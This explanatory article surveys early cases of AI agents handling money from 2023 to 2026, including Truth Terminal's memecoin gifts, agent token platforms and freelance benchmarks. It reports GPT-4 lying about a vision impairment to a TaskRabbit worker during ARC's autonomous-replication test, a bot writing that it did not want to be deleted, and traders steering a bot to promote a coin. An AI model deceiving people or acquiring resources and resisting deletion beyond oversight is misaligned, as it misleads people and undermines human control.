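# Early cases of AI agents earning, receiving and holding money, 2023 to 2026

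## What it means for an AI agent to have money

Since 2023 people and companies have let AI agents (programs built on language models) handle real money. Some sent the agents cryptocurrency as gifts. Others paid them for tasks, gave them funds to trade with, put them in charge of shops or told them to start a business. In all of these cases the payer had agreed to pay, unlike in thefts and hacks by AI agents.

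An AI agent can "have money" in several senses. It may be able to spend from an account that a company owns. Its developer may call a balance "the agent's" but be the only one able to withdraw it. Or the agent's program may hold the key to the funds, though the legal owner is presumably still a person or company.

### Agents and wallets

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as sending email, posting or paying. The programmer Willison (2025) settled on much the same wording in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, after collecting 211 definitions through an appeal on Twitter. In each turn of the loop, the model writes a request for an action, and an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the agent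 reaches its goal or hits another stopping condition. An agent told to buy a birthday card for under $5 might search for shops, read the prices, place an order, check for the confirmation email and stop. Engineers use the word scaffolding for the prompts, tools, memory and procedures around the model that make this work.

A way to pay is one more tool an AI agent can be given. It can be a card number or a bank login, but some of the best-known early cases used cryptocurrency, which is recorded on a blockchain, a shared record of balances and transfers with copies on many computers and no central operator. A wallet is an account on a blockchain, controlled by whoever holds its private key, a secret number that authorises transfers out of the wallet. A second, public key lets other people send money in. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin by staff of the US Securities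 and Exchange Commission, likens the private key to a password and the public key to an email address. The wallet stores the keys, not the coins, and anyone who loses the private key without a backup permanently loses access.

Suppose a developer creates a wallet for an agent, posts its address on the agent's social media profile and stores the private key where the agent's payment tool can use it. Anyone can then send the agent money. If the developer kept a copy of the key, both the developer and the agent can send money out. A wallet's private key can't be changed, so giving the agent sole control would mean moving the coins to a new wallet.

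Banks, by contrast, must know who their customers are, can freeze accounts, and can often reverse a payment that went to the wrong place. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that blockchain transfers generally lack these controls. However, issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value such as one dollar, can freeze them, and the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money often check identities. A wallet itself requires no application form or proof of being human, so it is an easy way to give an agent access to money, but if the agent makes a mistaken payment, it generally can't be reversed.

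### Memecoins

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency with no product or income behind it, whose price depends on the attention it attracts. The promoter typically starts with a joke, a character or a news event and tries to get an online crowd to buy and trade the token. According to the SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, such coins resemble collectibles and give the holder no right to future income or to the assets of any business. The staff concluded that US securities law does not protect people who buy them. Memecoins are relevant here because Truth Terminal, an AI account on the social network X, received them in its wallet.

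Headlines about memecoins usually give a market capitalisation, which is the last price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens. If a memecoin has a billion tokens and the latest buyer paid one cent for one, its market capitalisation is $10 million. An agent that holds 100 million of the tokens has $1 million on paper. The amount the agent could get by selling them depends on liquidity, the money available to buy the token at prices near the current one. If buyers near one cent have only $50,000 between them, they could buy about five million of the agent's tokens, and the rest would sell for far less or not at all.

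### Custody and ownership

Custody means practical control over money, with or without legal ownership. For example, a cashier has custody of the cash in the till, but the shop owns it.

*Legal challenges in relation to digital assets*, by the law professor Gullifer (2024), distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, the owner keeps both control and ownership of the asset. In the second, the owner hands control to a custodian but still owns the asset, and does not lose it if the custodian becomes insolvent. In the third, the owner transfers both control and ownership in return for a promise of an equivalent asset later, and has only a claim against the new owner. Money in a wallet that an agent operates could in principle fall under any of these, depending on what the people involved agreed.

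A private key gives its holder more control than a password does. An expert panel of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that offers guidance on English law and new technology, explained the difference in a March 2026 report, which the law firm DLA Piper summarises in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026). Someone with a private key can move the asset independently of any court decision. Knowing the password to a bank account does not give someone genuine control of the money, because the bank owes its customer the same debt whatever happens to the entry in its ledger. An agent with a company's card number is therefore in a weaker position than an agent with a key, because the bank can cancel the card.

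A person can own bitcoin without having custody of it, as an English High Court case that did not involve AI shows. In *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor*, Cotter (2026) noted that nobody disputes Ping Fai Yuen's ownership of about 2,323 bitcoin, worth between £160 million and £180 million during the proceedings. Yuen kept the private key on an offline device behind a PIN, but anyone who learned his 24-word backup phrase could recreate the wallet elsewhere. In August 2023 someone moved the coins without his consent. They are now held at 71 addresses, and Yuen cannot spend them. The court has not decided who moved them.

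### Why people began to ask

Safety researchers wrote about AI systems acquiring money before there were many cases to observe. They argued that money helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI system might try to acquire it without being asked. In March 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the risks of the company's new model, repeated this argument and reported a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers then investigated whether such a program, running on a rented cloud computer with a small amount of money and an account for calling a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop.

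ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at this. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC had tested early versions of the model, could not train them further for the task, and did not have access to the version released to the public, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI listed tasks that ARC tried, such as installing a language model on a new server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, but gave no earnings figure.

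The TaskRabbit job became famous because the model claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. A later and fuller account, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, makes the model look less independent. The researchers prompted the model to hire someone and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and the details of a debit card with $250 on it. The browsing tool did not exist yet, so a researcher typed and clicked as the model instructed. When the model got stuck on a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, the researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint to go back to the worker. The last puzzle expired before the model could submit the answer. The model earned no money and spent $28.64 of what it had been given, before a 10% tip.

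In December 2023 the same team, by then renamed METR, called this group of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that an agent acquires resources, copies itself and copes with new obstacles (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They warned that once a system can do this, it may become much harder to place bounds on what it can do. Money matters here because an agent that can pay for its own computers does not depend on the ones its developer provides.

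In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Mustafa Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, thought that language models had passed or nearly passed the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in conversation. He proposed to test what an AI can get done instead. The AI would be given $100,000 and would have to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would need to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run advertising. A human would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. In July 2023 Suleyman wrote that something like this could be "as little as two years away", and that there should be a discussion, and likely a pause, before anyone released such a system.

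To "make" $1 million, in his wording, could mean $1 million in sales or in profit. An agent that spends heavily on stock and advertising might reach that figure in sales while losing all the money it started with.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave both kinds of reason in its 2025 report on Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small office shop. The economic reason was that a model's usefulness at work depends on whether it can keep going for days or weeks without help, and running a shop is a fairly simple way to test this. The other reason, closer to ARC's, was that an AI that could improve itself and earn money without human intervention would be "a striking new actor in ...". Anthropic added that criminals might use money-making agents to finance themselves, and that more autonomous systems might one day have their own reasons to acquire resources without human oversight.

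### Five questions and a sum

Neither a wallet balance nor a sales figure settles whether an agent has earned anything. Five questions make the cases comparable.

1. Who paid, and why? A customer who wants a cheap mug tells us something about the agent as a business. A fan who sends a gift, or a buyer who mostly wants a story about dealing with an AI, tells us about the agent's fame.
2. Who did the work? In the TaskRabbit episode a human worked the browser and supplied a key idea. Help of this kind is easy to leave out of a retelling.
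3. Who could move the money? This is the question of custody, and the answer is often more than one party.
4. What was left after all costs, including the cost of running the model?
5. Could it be repeated? If a hundred people each give an agent money to trade with, a few will probably do well by luck, and those are the ones the public hears about. Novelty also wears off, so the tenth agent to try a stunt should expect less than the first.

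The fourth question needs a definition:

*Net profit = receipts − (goods + fees + advertising + wages + rent + compute cost)*

Receipts here are payments from customers and other payers. Starting capital does not count, because an owner who funds an agent is only moving their own money. Compute cost is the cost of running the model. The model's developer usually charges a fee per token, which is a word or part of a word, and charges separately for the text the model reads and the text it writes.

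A hypothetical agent sells printed mugs online for a month. It sells 40 at $15 each and takes in $600. The supplier charges $8 a mug, a total of $320. The sales platform and card company take $45, advertising costs $150, and a person earns $40 for two hours spent on returns. With no rent to pay, $45 is left, and many accounts of such a shop would stop there and report a small profit.

The model has been running all month, however. Suppose it takes 3,000 steps, and at each one reads 30,000 tokens of instructions, notes and email and writes 500. That is 90 million tokens read and 1.5 million written. For Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, Anthropic lists a price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, so the compute cost is $90 plus $7.50. The sum is now:

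*$600 − ($320 + $45 + $150 + $40 + $0 + $97.50) = −$52.50*

The shop has lost money on $600 in revenue. The result also depends on technical choices that customers wouldn't notice. Anthropic charges $1.25 per million tokens to store text that the model has read, then 10 cents per million when the model reads it again soon afterward. If nine-tenths of the reading were charged at the lower price and the rest at the storage price, compute would cost about $27 and the shop would end the month about $18 ahead.

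Unpaid help can distort the figure more than token prices do. If the mug shop's developer also spent twenty hours repairing its software without charge, the formula would include no cost for that time. At the $20 an hour the shop pays for handling returns, the repairs would have cost $400.

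## Gifts and memecoins: Truth Terminal and the tokens that followed

In October 2024 Truth Terminal, an AI account on X, became famous as the first AI millionaire. Its money came as gifts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin that July, and in October traders sent it a memecoin that a stranger had named after one of its posts. The account had nothing to sell except the attention it drew, and the bot could not pay or trade on its own.

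### How Ayrey built the bot

Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, set two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other in March 2024, according to the timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. He called the project Infinite Backrooms. He told Pirate Wires that about a third of the roughly 9,000 conversations drifted towards Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist ideas. In one conversation, the models invented a mock religion around "goatse", an obscene picture from the early web.

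Ayrey next tried to make a model of himself that could take over his side of such conversations. He further trained Llama, a model anyone can download, on his own chats with Claude. A mistake in his code gave far too much weight to the times Claude had refused a request, for example to write jokes about goatse. The result, as Ayrey tells it, was a crude, attention-seeking version of his teenage self, which wrote that it did not want to be deleted. In June 2024 he gave it an account on X.

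### The bitcoin grant

Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm a16z, was one of the account's first few dozen followers. In early July the bot posted that it and Andreessen were discussing whether he might buy it and set it free. He proposed a grant instead. According to Ettinger in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...*, the bot responded by asking for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. On 9 July Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000.

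The bot also pitched him a token that only people who had interacted with the account often enough could buy. In *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, Squiffs describes followers replying repeatedly in the hope of qualifying. Nothing came of this plan, but the bot was posting about a token three months before any token existed.

It is hard to say how much of the negotiating the bot did on its own. The day after the grant, Walker (2024) wrote in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* that Ayrey acknowledged acting as a curator, prompting the model and posting what it wrote. Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, since hundreds of other people were also trying to get its attention, but offered no evidence for this. Ettinger found that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the bitcoin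 through a series of other wallets. It was unclear whether the bot had any access to the money.

### A stranger creates GOAT

In October the bot began posting about an imaginary species, "Goatseus Maximus". On 10 October someone used pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a memecoin, to make a token of that name with the ticker GOAT. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* page identifies the creator only as the pump.fun user @EZX7c1. Ayrey has said that neither he nor the bot made it. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, also credit an anonymous developer.

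People who had bought GOAT then started writing to the bot about it. The bot read and answered posts that mentioned it, so any trader could put text in front of the model. According to Squiffs, they quickly coaxed it into discussing the token, and before long it posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." (Solana is the blockchain on which GOAT trades.) The Information reported that the bot promoted GOAT without any prompting from Ayrey, which may well be right but leaves out the traders' prompting. On a later occasion, according to Pirate Wires, the bot posted about a token after an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

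Blockworks reported later that month that traders had also got a Solana wallet address from the bot and sent nearly two million GOAT to it. Ettinger describes such gifts as a thank-you for the endorsement, while Blockworks places them right after the token's launch. The order matters a little because tokens that arrive before an endorsement look more like an advertising fee than a tip, even if nobody agreed on a price.

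GOAT launched with a market capitalisation of about $4,000. It passed $150 million on 14 October and $225 million the next day.

### How much Ayrey decided

A simpler version went viral on X, where a popular account, AISafetyMemes, wrote that Andreessen had sent bitcoin to an AI agent to help it escape, and that the agent had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* called this fake news. Ayrey owned the bot, could change its code and could shut it down at any time. He admitted that it ran semi-autonomously and often relied on human discretion. Protos added that Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey. It quoted no statement from Andreessen about this, but it is hard to see who else could have been the legal recipient.

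Ayrey explained his part in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. A language model can continue the same text in many ways. Ayrey looks at several of these continuations, which he calls branches, picks the ones that interest him and lets the model carry on from there. Blockworks described the result as posts that the AI writes and Ayrey approves.

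In late October, however, Ayrey insisted that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he put no messages into its prompts. The two statements are compatible, because a person who chooses among drafts can strongly influence what an account posts without writing any of it. If one draft in ten promotes a coin, that person can choose drafts so that all of the account's posts promote coins or none do.

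Ayrey's choice among the bot's drafts may have mattered less than usual in the GOAT episode. After traders flooded the account with messages, he complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every draft promoted some coin. If that was literally true, he could have kept the bot off the subject only by posting nothing or by changing what it read. He eventually did change what it read, with a filter that reduced its dealings with crypto accounts. He also told Pirate Wires that he does not let it tweet some things.

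In Ettinger's account, Ayrey intervened less. He had the login but did not post, and had deleted only two posts. The arrangement may have changed between July and October. Nearly all of these details come from Ayrey, who owned GOAT and had reason to keep buyers interested.

On 20 October the bot misspelled "groups", and traders decided that a human must be behind the account. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that GOAT fell nearly 60%, to 21 cents, before recovering to 39 cents. Ayrey said the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads Twitter, because it starts to imitate what it has read. Language models do make such mistakes, so the typo was poor evidence of whether a human wrote the post. But the sell-off suggests that a good part of GOAT's price depended on people believing that the AI acted alone.

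In the same exchange, Ayrey said that he controlled the bot's wallet and planned to move it to a legal entity. Blockworks noted that the bot could not yet sign transactions. Truth Terminal had not really attempted Suleyman's test, in which an AI turns $100,000 into $1 million, though some admirers thought it was close to passing. None of the money in its Solana wallet came from investing Andreessen's grant, and it had not designed, bought or sold anything.

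### What the wallet was worth

Published figures for Truth Terminal's wallet differ widely, mostly because GOAT's price moved so fast. A sceptic quoted by Ettinger put the wallet at $300,000 on Tuesday 15 October. By Wednesday evening, when little had changed except that GOAT's price had risen, Ettinger put it at just under $500,000. Nearly two million tokens are worth about $300,000 when GOAT's market capitalisation is $150 million, and about $500,000 when it is $250 million. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put the wallet at more than $500,000 when GOAT's market capitalisation was just under $300 million.

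Ayrey's own tokens are a second source of confusion. He disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth $490,000 on 21 October, and said he had not traded any. Together, he and the bot had a little over three million tokens, which fits Blockworks' estimate that the two wallets held about 0.3% of the supply of one billion.

The third source is everything else that people sent. Promoters sent tokens for publicity, since people watching the famous wallet would see the coins' names. By late October the wallet contained more than 300 kinds of token, most with no real value. SCOOP had replaced GOAT as the largest holding. Fans had found an outline for a coin of that name in the old Claude transcripts, where a character wanted half the supply for himself. They created the coin and sent that half to the bot. Blockworks saw the holding valued at over $7 million in the morning and $4.4 million later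 that day.

| Date | What is counted | Value on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | The bot's Solana wallet | $300,000 |
| 16 October 2024 | The same wallet | just under $500,000 |
| 21 October 2024 | Ayrey's own 1.25 million GOAT | $490,000 |
| Late October 2024 | SCOOP in the bot's wallet | $7 million, then $4.4 million |
| 17 November 2024 | Two million GOAT at the record price | $2.7 million |
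| 24 November 2026 | Two million GOAT | $20,000 |

The figures in the last two rows were calculated by multiplication, not taken from reports of what the wallet held. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* page dates the record price, $1.36, to 17 November 2024, when the market capitalisation was about $1.36 billion. By 24 November 2026 the price had fallen more than 99%, to 1.02 cents, and the market capitalisation was about $10.2 million, according to Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price*. If the bot's wallet still holds its original GOAT, those tokens are worth less than half of what Andreessen gave.

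Other totals given for the wallet are $1.5 million and $40 million. Its GOAT alone could have been worth $1.5 million, at a price of about 75 cents, but could never have been worth $40 million, so that figure must include other gifts. Fartcoin, another token inspired by the bot's posts, is a likely candidate. It reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025, when 1.7% of the supply would have been worth $40 million.

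### Why paper wealth overstates money

Many memecoins trade in automated pools, where a short formula gives the difference between a holding's paper value and what selling it would bring in. A pool is a program that holds tokens and dollars (or another currency), and anyone can put in one and take out the other. In the usual design, each trade keeps the number of tokens, *x*, multiplied by the number of dollars, *y*, constant. For a very small trade, the price per token is *y/x*.

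Suppose someone sells *d* tokens to the pool and receives *r* dollars. The pool now has more tokens and fewer dollars, but the product has to be the same as before:

*(x + d)(y − r) = xy, so r = y·d/(x + d)*

A hypothetical pool holds 10 million tokens and $3 million, so the price is 30 cents per token. A holder of 5 million tokens has $1.5 million on paper, but would get $3 million × 5/15, or $1 million, by selling them all. A holder of 30 million tokens has $9 million on paper, but would get $3 million × 30/40, or $2.25 million. That larger sale would leave the pool with 40 million tokens and $750,000, and the price would be less than 2 cents.

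The seller receives *x/(x + d)* of the paper value, which is two-thirds in the smaller sale and a quarter in the larger one. No sale can bring in more than the $3 million in the pool. These calculations leave out trading fees and assume that nobody else buys in the meantime. A seller who sells slowly while new buyers keep arriving will do better, though one as closely watched as Truth Terminal might do worse, since a typo was enough to make other holders sell.

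SCOOP illustrates the formula. The bot's wallet held about half of all the tokens, so a pool could have contained at most the other half. With *x* no larger than *d*, selling everything into one pool would have brought in at most half of the paper value, or $3.5 million out of $7 million. In practice the seller gets less, because buyers keep many of the tokens in their own wallets and the pool is smaller.

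The bot's GOAT holding is small enough to sell, but it has lost nearly all its value. Solana Compass lists about $523,000 of liquidity for GOAT, and such figures usually count the tokens in the pools as well as the dollars. If half of that is dollars and the pools behave like one large pool, the bot's two million GOAT would sell for about $19,000 of their $20,000 paper value. GOAT holders as a group are worse off, because their tokens are worth $10.2 million on paper and the pools contain perhaps $260,000 to pay them. GOAT also trades on ordinary exchanges such as OKX and Bybit, where there are more buyers, but probably not $10 million worth.

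### Tokens attached to agents

Truth Terminal's token came from a stranger, but within weeks other projects were including a token from the start. Virtuals Protocol, a website where developers create an agent along with its token, introduced its token sales in October 2024. ai16z, whose name is a pun on Andreessen's firm, followed in November, along with Eliza, open-source software for building agents. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) treats these two events as the start of the market in agents that claim to invest money.

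A new token on Virtuals starts on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with every purchase, so the earliest buyers pay the least. When enough people have bought, the token "graduates" to an ordinary trading pool. Traders pay a 1% fee on each purchase or sale. According to Blockworks' notes on Virtuals' revenue, 70% of the fee on a graduated token goes to the agent's creator and 30% to Virtuals. Before graduation, the fees have historically gone to Virtuals. The platform also charges for launching a token, at one point 10 of its own VIRTUAL tokens and later 100.

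Some launches have an extra fee meant to deter "snipers", traders whose software buys in the first seconds and sells to slower buyers. The fee starts at 99% and drops by one percentage point a minute until it reaches the normal 1%. Virtuals uses the proceeds to buy and destroy the agent's tokens.

If traders buy and sell $1 million of an agent's token in a day, they pay $10,000 in fees, of which the creator receives $7,000. The creator gets the same amount whether the price rises or falls, and whether or not the agent does anything useful. These fees are a steadier source of income than a gift of tokens, which the holder has to sell to get money. But the creator who receives them is a person or company, and the agent has money only if its developers put some in a wallet it can use.

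Agents on Virtuals can also charge for work. The customer, often another agent, pays into escrow, and the money is released when the job is complete. The agent's team keeps 60% of the payment, and another 30% goes to buying back the agent's token. Coin Bureau cites platform figures, which it warns are unaudited, showing that agents had completed about 2.28 million jobs for $4.08 million in total by 7 October 2026, or about $1.80 a job. DefiLlama's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* page shows about $45 million in fees for 2025 alone, mainly from launching and trading tokens, which is about 11 times the total paid for jobs.

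Coin Bureau points out that owning an agent's token does not automatically mean owning the agent's business or a share of its revenue, which depends on each project's contracts. *Toward Web 4.0*, a 2026 paper on agents and blockchains, cites an earlier study by Mafrur that concluded that AI tokens are mainly used for speculation, while most of the computing happens elsewhere. *Toward Web 4.0* also found that Virtuals' own token, VIRTUAL, made up about 90% of the market value of the 13 projects it compared. One reason is that people must use VIRTUAL to trade the platform's agent tokens, so interest in any agent supports VIRTUAL.

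*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* records that the combined market capitalisation of AI agent tokens peaked in January 2025 and had fallen by 88% to 99% by the middle of the year. VIRTUAL dropped from $5.10 in early January to 56 cents within the quarter. Memecoins in general fell over the same months, so the agents' own performance can't fully explain the decline. AMBCrypto reports that weekly trading volume in agent tokens also fell, from nearly $2.5 billion in December 2024 to $54 million in early March. This hurt developers more directly than the fall in prices, since their fees are a percentage of volume. Virtuals' fees fell from $19.5 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $7 million in the third.

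### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The next wave of tokens came in January 2026 with OpenClaw, free software for running a personal AI agent, and Moltbook, a social network where agents post and people mostly watch. Traders moved to Base, a blockchain run by the exchange Coinbase. On 26 January, Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation launched CLAWD, an agent that can write and publish programs on a blockchain. Its token soon reached a market capitalisation of $40 million, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Deployers Rally as CLAWD Surges*. MOLT, a token named after Moltbook, rose by more than 7,000% and passed $42 million in early February, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Moltbook and Social AI Agents* (2026).

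MOLT's relationship to Moltbook resembled GOAT's to Truth Terminal. DL News could not confirm that Moltbook's team had launched MOLT or was involved with it. A rival token, MOLTBOOK, was created through Bankr, a service that creates tokens on request and lets an account claim part of the trading fees. TokenPost reported that Moltbook's X account appeared to have claimed some of those fees. Such fees let a project collect money from a token that someone else made, without holding or selling it.

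Some agents on Moltbook promoted tokens themselves. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), an analysis of the site's discussions, lists among its best-connected accounts one that offered to help other agents launch tokens through Bankr and another for tipping agents in MOLT. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that 28,639 posts in a sample of 137,485 contained the keyword for minting a token called CLAW. The most prolific crypto posters belonged to coordinated groups of accounts, probably run by a small number of people, so the promotion may not show agents building an economy of their own. Other agents were not very interested in posts on crypto, which had an average score of 34, compared with 96 for the rest.

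These tokens faded faster than the earlier ones. ChainCatcher counted about 31 projects around OpenClaw and found the larger tokens down as much as 60% from their peaks, while the whole crypto market was falling.

### Could another agent do the same?

Truth Terminal had a precursor in Turbo, a memecoin that a man named Mankind created using GPT-4 in May 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it had made him a multi-millionaire on paper. Turbo, GOAT and the Moltbook tokens each took off when something about AI was new: a chatbot that could plan a coin, a bot that seemed to get rich by joking, and a website full of agents talking to one another. Such windfalls recur, but they seem to go to whoever is attached to the latest novelty rather than to agents that copy the previous one.

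Few of the tokens that followed Truth Terminal became valuable. Pirate Wires writes of thousands of memecoins made in the bot's honour. Fartcoin became enormous, but most of the others that reached the bot's wallet were worth nothing. In *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), 195 of the 275 agent tokens in a first survey were still trading at the second. The second survey counted 979 tokens, and the median market capitalisation had fallen from $5.2 million to $234,397. Two-thirds of the tokens were below $1 million, and the top ten held 58% of the total value. Some of the increase in tokens came from the second survey's broader coverage, but total market value did not grow as fast as the number of tokens.

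Creating a token costs very little, so a successful one quickly attracts more competitors than buyers can keep track of. On 2 February 2026, people and agents created 21,870 tokens on Clanker, another launch service on Base, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*. Clanker's daily trading record, set two days earlier, was $364 million. If that trading were spread evenly over 21,870 tokens, each would have about $16,600 in trades and, at Virtuals' rate of 1%, $166 in fees before the platform took its share. But trading is never spread evenly, and part of the $364 million was in older tokens, so a typical new token probably earned its creator a few dollars or nothing.

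## Freelance jobs and other paid tasks

A freelancer on a site such as Upwork finds a job, persuades the client to hire them, does the work, gets the client to accept it and collects the payment. An AI agent that earned money this way would have customers who wanted its work, unlike Truth Terminal. But most of the evidence concerns only whether agents can do the work well enough. People have usually found the jobs for them, and in the largest tests nobody paid for the work.

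### Devin's Upwork job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. One of the launch videos showed Devin working on a job from Upwork, and Cognition promised in the description that viewers would see it make money. The client had asked for written instructions on how to use a rented Amazon server to run existing software that detects road damage in photographs.

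A month later the programmer Carl Brown reviewed the video on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs, and pointed out that nobody in it pays Devin. Someone at Cognition had picked the job and given Devin a shortened description that left out the client's request for instructions. Devin instead got the software running and wrote a report on some sample photographs. Some of the errors the video shows it fixing were in code it had written. Brown got the software running in about 36 minutes, while the times visible in the video suggest that Devin took more than six hours.

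In the demonstration, Devin got someone else's outdated software to run, which was a respectable result for an agent in early 2024. But it was an incomplete example of an agent earning money, because a person found the job, Devin did not have to win it, and its output was not what the client had asked for.

### XBOW's bug bounties

A bug bounty is a reward a company offers to whoever first reports a security flaw in its products. The company publishes the rules and anyone can start looking, so an agent doesn't have to persuade a client to hire it. Judging a report is also fairly objective, because the attack either works or doesn't, and the agent can test it before sending the report.

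In June 2025 an agent built by the security company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a site that runs bounty programmes for many companies. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. XBOW said the agent found the flaws automatically, but its security team reviewed the reports before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. By then companies had fixed 130 of the flaws. Another 208 reports were duplicates, which usually earn nothing.

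XBOW's HackerOne results are much better evidence of an agent's ability than Devin's video, since outside companies examined the agent's work and acted on it. They are weaker evidence of income, because HackerOne's leaderboard ranks reputation points, some programmes offer no money, and XBOW described its climb by counting reports rather than dollars. Any bounties would have gone to XBOW, which also had to pay for compute and reviewers' wages. Investors put $75 million into the company that same month, so the ranking was probably worth more to XBOW as advertising than as income.

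### Whose account it is

Freelance sites are designed for human workers. Upwork asks freelancers to verify their identity, and its terms have long forbidden bots on the site without its permission. Freelancers can generally use AI to do the work unless the client objects. The easiest way for an agent to earn money on Upwork is therefore through a person who holds the account, deals with the client and receives the payment. Such income would look like the person's own, so outsiders cannot measure how much of the work on these sites agents already do.

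An account in someone's name also gives the site a way to stop the agent. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, discuss agents that might one day pay for their own operation. They note that an agent with plenty of money still depends on its host and on any account that requires an identity, and can be disabled through either. (Banks check identities too, which makes it harder for an agent to collect ordinary money.)

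Markets built for agents, such as the one on Virtuals, avoid some of these obstacles. But the average job there pays less than $2, and because some of the customers are other agents, it is unclear how much of the money comes from people who needed the work. Qu and colleagues also cite a report by Benavides of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week through the platform's payments, or about 10 cents a post before the cost of writing them.

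Users have also tried OpenClaw, the personal agent software behind the January 2026 token craze, for freelance work. But in April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods in realistic conditions.

### SWE-Lancer: a million dollars of software jobs

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, give much more systematic evidence about the work itself. In February 2025 OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of more than 1,400 software jobs posted on Upwork with payouts totalling $1 million. The jobs came from the expense-management company Expensify and ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature.

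In 764 of the tasks, worth about $415,000, the model had to write the code. Automated tests, which experienced engineers had checked three times, then operated the finished program as a user would. In the other 724 tasks, worth about $585,000, the model acted as a manager. It read several freelancers' proposals for a job and had to choose the one the real manager had chosen. The model was credited with the full price of a job if it succeeded and with nothing if it failed.

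Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the first models tested, "earned" about $403,000. No money was paid, and even as an estimate the sum is generous, because more than half of the million dollars was for choosing proposals. Expensify had paid those prices to the freelancers who did the work, not to the managers who chose the proposals. The models were worse at writing the code than at choosing proposals, and *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) summarizes the first results as showing that leading models could not solve most of the tasks.

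That paper introduces a similar benchmark with automatic scoring, but its reported total value doesn't match its other figures. It describes more than 1,100 programming tasks with an average estimated price of about $306 and a total value of roughly $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at $306 each come to about $337,000.

### The Remote Labor Index

Software is unusually easy to test automatically. The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) covers a wider range of freelance work, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and uses human judges. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 per project. They then added some projects from elsewhere and removed unsuitable ones, which left 240 projects.

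Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and about $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

The agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Human evaluators compare this with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page reports that three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, with 94.4% agreement.

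The benchmark also measures "dollars earned", the total that the professionals had charged for the projects the agent completed. An agent that completed every project would score $143,991. Qu and colleagues misleadingly describe the RLI as showing agents completing projects on Upwork. The agents worked from old briefs and had no clients, and the only freelancers paid were those who sold their samples.

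When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5 scored 1.7%. Scores rose slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Result | Leading agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
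| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
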